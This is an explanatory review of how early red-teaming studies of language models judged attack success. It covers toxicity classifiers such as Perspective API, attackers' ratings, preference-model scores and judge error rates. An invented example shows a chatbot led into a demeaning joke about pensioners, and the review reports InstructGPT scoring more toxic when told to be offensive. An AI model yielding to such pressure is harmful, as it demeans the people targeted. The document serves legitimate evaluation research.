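# Toxicity classifiers, attackers' ratings and harmlessness scores as measures of success in early red teaming of language models

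## How an attack on a language model is judged a success

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful output in order to find and fix its faults. Several AI developers took up the practice between 2019 and 2022, and all of them needed a way to decide whether an attack had worked. They relied mainly on three measures: an automatic classifier of toxic or offensive text, the attacker's own rating of the result, and a score from a preference model, which is a second model trained on people's judgments of which of two replies is less harmful.

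A language model is a program that continues text. It is trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given an opening, or prompt, it writes a continuation one token at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply on one try and an offensive one on the next. A suitable prompt can turn such a model into a chatbot. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a DeepMind chatbot made this way. The language model Gopher was given a hand-written text followed by the conversation so far, and it wrote the next turn.

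Researchers red-team language models because they worry that a model will do things in public that nobody saw it do in the laboratory. Perez and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users led it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

Nothing in a chatbot's reply marks an attack as a success or a failure. A few harms can be checked mechanically. Perez and colleagues, for example, mention a short program that looks for a social security number in the reply. Offensiveness has no such check. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic told paid attackers to make an assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They left "harmful" undefined because they considered the notion complex and subjective, and they listed what constitutes a successful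 attempt among the field's open questions.

Researchers have not settled how to judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the chosen judge counts as successful. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that "successful" may mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that its answer achieved the harmful aim. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none.

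### The main studies, 2017 to 2022

- In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, gathered comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to help identify personal attacks.
- Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would let through.
- Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave language models the openings of sentences from the web and scored the continuations with Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier.
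- Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had crowdworkers goad chatbots into unsafe replies and label each reply.
- Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write attacks on another, with a classifier as the judge.
- Ganguli and colleagues (2022) collected attackers' ratings and preference-model scores for the same conversations.

### One joke, three verdicts

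In an invented exchange, a user tells a chatbot that he is writing a speech for a retirement party and wants something funny about pensioners and technology. The chatbot offers a gentle line about passwords on sticky notes. He calls it dull, says the guest of honour loves rough humour, and asks for more bite. The chatbot then writes that explaining a phone to a pensioner is like explaining it to a sofa, except that the sofa doesn't ask you to start again. The user asks whether pensioners are really no better than furniture, and the chatbot answers, "Pretty much."

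A classifier is a program that has learned, from examples labelled by people, to sort items into classes. A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, which in Perspective's case runs from 0 to 1. A toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The user picks a threshold, and any text that scores above it counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5. The sofa joke might score 0.2, because it contains no swear words or slurs and, as the same researchers note, detectors of this kind rely too heavily on such words. Xu and colleagues, discussing lists of banned words, observe that a chatbot can still build an unsafe reply entirely from safe ones. "Pretty much" would score close to zero on its own, because the offence lies in the question before it. A classifier that also reads the preceding conversation, like the one Perez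 and colleagues trained, could at least catch it. With a classifier that reads only the reply and a threshold of 0.5, the attack would count as a failure.

The attacker may well disagree. At the end of each conversation, Ganguli and colleagues asked attackers to rate from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad. The invented user wanted a demeaning joke and got one, along with an endorsement, so he might give a 4. Another attacker who wanted a slur might give the same transcript a 1. Xu and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to judge the replies rather than their own success. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed how much of the population would agree: almost nobody, under a tenth, under half, or more than half.

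A preference model gives each reply a score that ranks it against other replies. Ganguli and colleagues showed attackers two candidate replies at every turn, had them pick the more harmful one, and used those choices to train the model to give more harmful replies lower scores. On this harmlessness scale, a polite refusal might get 1.5, the sofa joke −0.5, and advice on how to stalk a neighbour −3 (all three figures are invented). The scale has no threshold at which an attack counts as a success. The researchers summarised each conversation by its lowest score, so a conversation in which the joke was the lowest-scoring reply would be recorded as −0.5.

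Evaluators also disagree about jokes in practice. Wan and colleagues describe a case in which Meta's Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's Moderation service, flagged the story for violence. A third classifier, and a language model given written criteria for harm, treated it as parody.

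### Harm, construct and instrument

Some of these disagreements are mistakes and some are not. Telling them apart requires a distinction from the social sciences between what a researcher wants to measure and what the researcher can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher has to infer it from something observable, perhaps income, and so has to assume a link between the two. Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes and hair, or whether standing height is the relevant quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) includes the toxicity of language among the things that cannot be observed directly.

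For red teaming it helps to keep three levels apart. Harm is what the developer wants to know about. The construct is an explicit definition of the harm in question, precise enough that people could argue about whether a given reply falls under it. The instrument is whatever produces the score: a classifier with its threshold, a rating form, a preference model. (Terms vary. Jacobs and Wallach use "construct" for the unobservable thing itself, and later work speaks of a "systematized concept" where the explicit definition is meant.)

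Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, work through a case close to the sofa joke, in which a developer wants to measure how much text demeaning social groups a system writes. The developer first chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then lists observable patterns that make a text demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an inanimate object or a disease. The measurement is a count of those patterns, and the developer does not have to decide until this stage whether crowdworkers, linguists or a classifier will do the counting.

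The sofa joke clearly fits that construct, since it likens pensioners to an inanimate object. It is less clear whether it fits Perspective's definition, because the user asked for the joke, enjoyed it and is not about to leave the discussion. A low toxicity score could therefore be accurate under one construct and wrong under the other. The attacker's rating measures another construct, roughly "I got what I was after", and the preference model's score measures yet another, "attackers would pick this reply as the more harmful of two". Developers seldom wrote these constructs down as definitions, but each one affects which attacks count as successes.

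A measure can fail in two ways. The instrument may not measure the construct accurately, as when a classifier misses a rude remark because the rudeness is indirect. Or the construct may not match the harm, in which case a better instrument doesn't help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of the second failure in *Comparison requires valid measurement*: defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A text search would apply this definition without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

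Wan and colleagues ran 1,040 replies from two models under attack through a toxicity classifier named ToxiGuardrail. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The classifier flagged only three replies, none of them among the 48. Most of the 48 gave harmful instructions in clean language, so they contained little toxic wording for the classifier to detect.

### From a judge's errors to the observed rate

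Once researchers have defined what a judge should measure, they can count its errors. A false positive is a harmless text that the judge flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful text that it counts as harmless. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Both rates assume that every text has a right answer, so Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy means little where nobody has defined success.

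Suppose now that a chatbot gives N replies under attack and that a share t of them is truly harmful. There are then t × N harmful replies, of which the judge flags TPR × t × N. The other (1 − t) × N replies are harmless, and the judge flags FPR × (1 − t) × N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the rate that a report would print:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

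With invented figures, let 50 of 1,000 replies be harmful, and let the judge have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless replies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All replies | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

When 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that catches four in five of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless replies gives an observed rate of 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Harmless replies are so numerous that the false alarms outnumber the harmful replies caught.

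The observed rate can also be too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and find where the bias changes sign. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low when it is above. For the invented judge, that point is one third. If 60% of the replies were harmful, it would report 52%.

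Provided that the TPR exceeds the FPR, the formula can also run backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Here (13.5% − 10%) ÷ 70% gives the original 5%. This correction requires knowing the two error rates, which takes a sample of replies that people have labelled by hand. The rates depend on the replies being judged as well as on the judge. A classifier may err more often on one chatbot's style than on another's, which matters when comparing two success rates.

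The formula requires yes-or-no verdicts, so it works with a classifier that has a threshold or with ratings that have a cutoff (3 and above, say), but not with an average harmlessness score.

Lowering the threshold makes a classifier miss fewer harmful replies but flag more harmless ones. At 0.15, the toxicity classifier would catch the sofa joke, but it would also flag every harmless reply that scores between 0.15 and 0.5. Perez and colleagues recommend a lower threshold when missed failures are the main concern, and they advise using a classifier with many false positives only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to check. Maple and colleagues tuned their automated judge to err towards flagging replies. It still missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies in a human-labelled set, and it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

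A poor judge can still produce an observed success rate close to the true one, because missed successes and false alarms can cancel out. Among the 1,040 replies that Wan and colleagues examined, human labels put the true rate at 4.6%, or 48 successes. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of these and raised 20 false alarms, so its 65 flags gave an observed rate of 6.3%. OpenAI's Moderation service caught only 13 and raised 45 false alarms, but its 58 flags gave an observed rate of 5.6%, which is closer to the true rate.

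## What the Perspective API measures

Jigsaw built Perspective API to help websites moderate their comment sections. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a newspaper's website can submit each new comment and receive a score for it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the idea to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women whom Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, had tried to silence. The group concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations, and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments. In January 2017 Fortune reported that Jigsaw, using material from Wikipedia, could measure how a personal attack on an editor correlated with how often that editor contributed afterwards.

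The service opened that year and was free to use. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021), and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later put the figure at almost two billion. Jigsaw expected websites to use the scores to warn commenters, help moderators sort their queues or let readers filter what they saw. It advised against removing comments based on a score alone because, as Rieder and Skop report, it expected its models always to make some mistakes. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's head of engineering, Lucy Vasserman, names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used the tool to evaluate their AI models' output and clean their training data. When a score alone decides whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, no moderator is there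 to catch the classifier's mistakes.

### What the annotators were asked

Perspective's definition of toxicity comes from the question its annotators answered. Researchers at Wikimedia and Jigsaw first studied a narrower category, personal attacks. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) started from 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked crowdworkers whether a comment contained "a personal attack or harassment". They had tested several phrasings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but agreement does not show that the question measures the harm.

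In a random sample of 37,611 comments, fewer than 1% were attacks, too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. About 17% of these were attacks. At least ten people labelled each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers note that other crowdsourced studies of abuse report similar figures.

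For the toxicity score, crowdworkers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The annotators' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either condition was enough.

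The difference affects ordinary cases. If two old friends cheerfully insult each other in a comment thread and nobody leaves, an annotator could still mark the insults as toxic because they are rude, although the published definition excludes them. A polite comment that describes an operation in disgusting detail might also count, because it drives readers away. The sofa joke about pensioners, a doubtful case under the published definition, would probably be toxic under the instructions because it is disrespectful.

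Jigsaw's wording varied, however. Annotators labelling data for its public machine-learning competitions saw a description of an unreasonable comment "that is somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion", as quoted in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. This wording again combines the two conditions. Jigsaw never published the full dataset behind its main toxicity models, so outsiders cannot tell how much each wording affected the scores.

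The second condition also rests on a claim about behaviour that the evidence only partly supports. In a Wikimedia survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54% of people who had experienced online harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The same remark may repel its target and entertain an onlooker, so its effect depends on the reader as much as on the text. The condition is even harder to apply to a chatbot, because the only person who could leave is often the one who provoked the remark.

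### From text to score

Wulczyn and colleagues trained their classifiers on the text of each comment alone, without the commenter's history or the rest of the discussion. The best version used short runs of characters instead of whole words, which helped it handle misspelled expletives. They also compared two ways of turning ten people's opinions of a comment into one training label. If seven called it an attack, the label could be "attack", the majority view, or 0.7, the fraction who said so. Training on the fractions worked better, even for predicting the majority view. The best classifier scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment about 97% of the time. The researchers judged its labels as good as the pooled judgment of three crowdworkers.

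Jigsaw's production models were more elaborate. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and passed the sequence through a neural network. Each language had its own model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that handles many languages at once. It takes in text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At every position it combines blocks of one to four bytes using learned weights, so it forms its own word fragments and needs no fixed vocabulary. A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, then processes the sequence, and a final layer converts the result into scores between 0 and 1.

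The developers first trained this model to fill in missing stretches of text from general web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it to predict toxicity from 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. They scored it on a scale where 1 means that every toxic comment ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than chance. The larger version averaged 0.919 across twelve languages, compared with 0.840 for a more conventional multilingual model. In English the gain over the existing service was small, from 0.974 to 0.977.

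Jigsaw launched the new model on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective had not previously supported. English kept its older model at that point, so the English-language scores in red-teaming work from 2020 and 2021 came from the earlier generation. Descriptions of the 2022 architecture do not apply to those scores.

Besides toxicity, Perspective scores severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. A separate set of experimental attributes is based on moderators' decisions on 16 million comments, which the *New York Times* gave to Jigsaw. One predicts whether a *Times* moderator would reject a comment, and others cover incoherence and spam. The main attributes might have let researchers record a threat and a swear word as different kinds of failure, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that most later work kept only the toxicity score.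 They also criticise Jigsaw for defining each attribute in a single sentence without explaining how the attributes relate to toxicity as a whole.

Perspective scores each text by itself, so it would miss the chatbot's "Pretty much". Research that Jigsaw took part in found that seeing the previous comment could reverse a significant share of annotators' judgments. Giving a classifier that comment did not appear to improve it, so an extra input field alone would not have fixed the problem.

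Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum by Talas and Hutchings, report that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text (roughly 80 or 90 English words) and that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit. If a chatbot's reply opened with a courteous paragraph and turned abusive in the next, it could get a low toxicity score because only the courteous part was scored. Rieder and Skop wrote in 2021 that longer passages received separate scores for different sections, so the limit may have applied differently at different times.

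### What a score of 0.7 means

According to a passage from Jigsaw's documentation that a user quotes on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. This fits the way Wulczyn and colleagues trained their best classifier. On that reading, the score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious one that half the readers miss.

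Jigsaw then adjusted the raw scores, and the adjustment undermines the simple reading. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, it normalised them against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic and half were not. Hardly any real collection of text looks like that. If 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in an evenly split collection, the chance in another collection depends on the share of toxic texts there. Write s for the score and p for that share. Provided that the toxic texts resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, and the harmless ones do too, Bayes' rule gives:

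probability of toxicity = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

A score of 0.7 gives 70% when p is 50%, as it should. It gives 21% when p is 10%, and roughly 2% when p is 1%, which is about the share of personal attacks in the random Wikipedia sample.

For *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) collected tweets directed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They selected 1,000 of these, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label each one. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that most annotators would call the tweet toxic.

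The even split is probably only part of the explanation. These annotators worked from the published definition, with its two conditions, so they may have been stricter than the crowdworkers whose labels trained the model. They also disagreed widely, with one finding 12 toxic tweets in the thousand and another finding 103. Still, the scores ranked tweets well. A toxic tweet scored higher than a harmless one about 90% of the time. The scores could therefore be used to judge which of two replies is more likely to be toxic, but not to conclude that a reply is 70% likely to be toxic.

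Vidgen and colleagues understood the normalisation as a convenience for moderators, who could keep a threshold of 0.8 when Jigsaw replaced the underlying model. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers generally used thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, and that Perspective gave German tweets much higher scores than their English translations. The choice of threshold can change a small result greatly. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the British data, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7. A red team that counted successes the same way could report five times as many by lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7.

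Researchers can correct the scores by labeling a sample by hand and fitting a curve from scores to observed frequencies. When Vidgen and colleagues fitted the curve on 80% of their tweets and tested it on the remaining 20%, the average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.25 to 0.06. The curve holds only for similar material, so a researcher studying chatbot replies would need to label a sample of chatbot replies.

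### Why researchers adopted it

Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases, followed citations and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. One of the researchers sorted the papers by hand.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
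| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The 61 evaluation papers cover benchmarks and audits as well as red teaming. The boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear. When Hartmann and colleagues used a language model to check the human sorting, the two agreed in about 80% of cases.

Researchers adopted Perspective in large part because it was convenient. It was free, accepted raw text and returned one number in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw raised usage limits on request. Jigsaw also published more about its system than commercial providers usually do, including datasets, guidance on thresholds and partial descriptions of the models. Once Perspective was built into widely used benchmarks, researchers who chose a different classifier could no longer compare their results with earlier work.

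Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers relied on Perspective's popularity in place of validation. They regard the many studies that tested it against human labels as weak evidence that it measured toxicity. Some of those labels recorded something else, such as hate speech, so a good result showed only that the scores tracked that. Labels that did record toxicity usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so agreement showed that the model had learned the scheme, not that the scheme was a good account of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues are most critical of papers that use toxicity scores to answer questions about the safety of language models without mentioning that toxicity and safety are different. They add that researchers sometimes used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the resulting models, and that Jigsaw retrained it without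 always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed that such changes had altered published rankings of language models.

The argument about labels shows that researchers lacked good grounds for treating the score as a measure of harm, though it would count against almost any classifier of abusive language from the period. The score could still be informative, and in direct comparisons Perspective often did better than the academic alternatives. On the election tweets, Vidgen and colleagues also tested a well-known academic hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues, using labels for hate instead of toxicity. It ranked a hateful tweet above a harmless one about 75% of the time, compared with Perspective's 90% for toxicity. Even its highest scores never corresponded to more than a 40%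 probability of hate. Hartmann and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 test on a day's worth of Twitter posts in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still outperformed the academic models.

Jigsaw also tested its own product for faults and published the results. Its researchers reported early on that the model scored harmless sentences as toxic when they named certain identities, and Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. Lees and colleagues tested the 2022 model on about two million sentences made from templates. For some terms, including the Japanese and Korean words for "homosexual", it ranked harmless sentences containing the term at least as high as toxic sentences without it. They wrote that the model needed further work. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness makes Perspective's failures unusually visible, and that the amount of criticism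 is not evidence that closed competitors were better.

### The closure

The Perspective API's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Rieder and Skop raised this possibility in 2021, asking, "What if Google decides to stop the project altogether?" Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced the demand for a standalone tool of this kind and that it wants to work on new challenges. In the notice, it offers users no help in moving to a replacement.

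Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through the Perspective API and released the results. The archive holds scores for 5.9 million text snippets on six attributes, with the date of each query. It contains identifiers in place of the texts, so researchers need the original dataset to see which text a score refers to. *RealToxicityPrompts* is among the 77, so researchers will be able to compare its published scores with those from the API's final year.

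The archive cannot replace the service. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model's replies on the same scale as an old model's, or test how much a sentence's score changes when "gay" is replaced with "tall". Nobody can recover the scores that a past version would have given either, because Perspective never reported which version had handled a request, and the archived scores come from whatever models were running in mid-2026. If a red team in 2021 published its success rate but not the chatbot's replies, nobody will be able to check that rate.

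Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions. Researchers could use the models to keep testing how Perspective behaved. To explain its errors, they would also need records of who the annotators were and which comments they saw.

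## Toxicity scores for text that models write

By 2020 researchers were also using Perspective to score text written by language models rather than by people in a discussion. Much of this work used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published along with results for five language models. Other developers then tested their own models on the same openings, and it became common to report a toxicity score for a new model.

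Gehman and colleagues scored text automatically with Perspective because they had at least 80 gigabytes of it, far more than people could read. To check the scores, three of the researchers labelled 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, agreement was 80%, and the correlation between their judgments and the scores was 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the web documents. Samples of 100 are too small to measure the drop precisely, but one would expect a classifier to do worse on text unlike its training data.

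### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The openings come from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the researchers scored sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. On their own, 21,744 prompts scored at least 0.5 and counted as toxic, while 77,272 scored lower. Usually only one half of a toxic sentence was toxic, so many of the prompts that seem harmless come from sentences that become toxic later.

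The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores the continuations without the prompt. Two figures summarise the results:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
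|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

About half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, even when a control code set CTRL to write like Wikipedia. GPT-3 did no better than the small version of GPT-2, although it was more than a thousand times larger. The researchers tested GPT-3 without OpenAI's content filter, according to the project's page at the Allen Institute for AI, so the result applies to the model rather than the product. For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others merely ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

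### What 25 tries do to a small rate

A toxicity probability of 0.50 does not mean that half of what GPT-3 writes is toxic. If each continuation has a probability p of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance that at least one in 25 is toxic is

1 − (1 − p)^25

If each sample has a 2% chance of being toxic, a model will fail on about 40% of prompts (1 − 0.98^25), where failing means producing at least one toxic sample in 25.

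The formula can also give a rough estimate of the share of continuations that were toxic from the published toxicity probability. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.50 would correspond to 2.7% of continuations. In practice, risk varies between prompts, which lowers the toxicity probability for a given average rate. If half the prompts had a 4% risk per continuation and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but the toxicity probability would be 32%. GPT-3's average rate on non-toxic prompts, as Perspective judged it, was therefore at least 2.7%.

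Taking the worst of many tries makes sense for a red team, because an attacker can try again and a product used by millions of people will eventually produce its rare outputs. It also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic and Perspective wrongly flags 2% of its continuations. If those errors were independent, the toxicity probability would again be 40%. In practice they would cluster on certain prompts, which would lower the figure somewhat. Expected maximum toxicity has the same weakness, because the highest of 25 scores may be a classifier error.

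The number of tries per prompt has to be the same for every model in a comparison. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. On non-toxic prompts, banning a list of offensive words lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.48 to 0.43, while further training on non-toxic web pages lowered it to 0.23. The best result, 0.17, came from PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's internal state at each step towards text that a small classifier rates as non-toxic. PPLM was slow, and the researchers write that they drew only ten continuations per prompt for it, although the caption of their results table gives 25. If ten is correct, PPLM had fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation. At a 2% risk per continuation, the toxicity probability is 18% with ten tries and 40% with 25.

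### InstructGPT's safety evidence

Developers soon reported such scores for large models, including DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM and GLaM. *GLaM* (2021) cautions that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem in an application.

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API and described them as less toxic "according to RealToxicityPrompts". InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a preference model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write text that the preference model scored highly.

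Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the detailed results in the accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Early in the project, they asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They stopped because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They then used narrower questions and public tests, including ones about toxicity, as proxies for harm.

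Their test differed from the original. They used 5,000 prompts spread evenly over the range of toxicity, had the model always pick the most likely next token, and averaged the scores. The figures therefore describe the model's most likely continuation of each prompt, and a toxic continuation that turns up once in 50 tries would leave no trace in them. The researchers ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. The average scores for the largest models were:

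| Instruction | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained on the contractors' examples only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful. Its average toxicity score was then 16% lower, and Ouyang and colleagues report about 25% fewer toxic outputs. With no instruction the two models scored almost the same, and when told to be offensive InstructGPT scored much higher. This is a natural result of the training, in which the researchers put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the model got better at following instructions, including bad ones.

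OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT called the reduction in toxicity small and warned that the models might be easier to misuse if someone instructed them to produce unsafe text. Unlike the paper, the announcement did not mention that the reduction depended on an instruction to be respectful. It also said that InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content, denigration of protected groups or encouragement of abuse, all of which were rare in both models' replies to customers' prompts.

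Contractors also rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts. Their ratings matched Perspective's scores in that InstructGPT was less toxic with the respectful instruction and about the same without one, so the difference was not an artifact of the classifier. The version trained only on examples was the least toxic of the three, but the contractors also rated its continuations as the worst fit to the prompts and liked them least, which a toxicity score cannot show. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this version may have written very short or broken text, and a model that writes almost nothing can get an excellent toxicity score.

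The evidence is even narrower for red teaming, because the prompts are fixed and the test cannot show what happens when a person adapts an attack to the model's replies. Of the three conditions, the offensive instruction is the closest to an attack, and InstructGPT did worst under it.

### When people read the same texts

A year after RealToxicityPrompts appeared, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to push a model's toxicity scores on it as low as they could, then asked people to read the results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), they started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and combined three methods. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, applied PPLM, and filtered the model's output with a second classifier. For the filtering, they sampled up to four continuations and kept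 the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

| Toxicity probability | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Toxicity probability fell sixfold on toxic prompts and 17-fold on non-toxic ones compared with the best earlier result, GPT-2 with PPLM. The strictest training filter kept 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtering also made it worse at modelling text by and about minority groups.

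For the human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues chose 300 continuations from each version of the model. Most scores were very low, so they oversampled high-scoring texts and corrected for this when they computed averages. At least three people rated each text on Perspective's four-point scale. The raters' agreement, 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, was close to that of the Wikipedia annotators.

The methods did reduce toxicity by these readers' ratings, which were generally lower for versions with lower Perspective scores. But the readers judged most of the strongly detoxified versions' continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75 to be harmless, and the share of such false positives grew as the methods became stronger. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

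Part of this growth would occur even if the classifier stayed as good as it was, because wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags as toxic text becomes rarer. If a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, cutting the toxic texts from 200 to 5 in every 1,000 raises the share of flags that are wrong from about 5% to 71%. The filters also remove the easy cases first. The two classifiers disagree about any text that passes an output filter but that Perspective still flags, so these texts are likely to include many mistakes.

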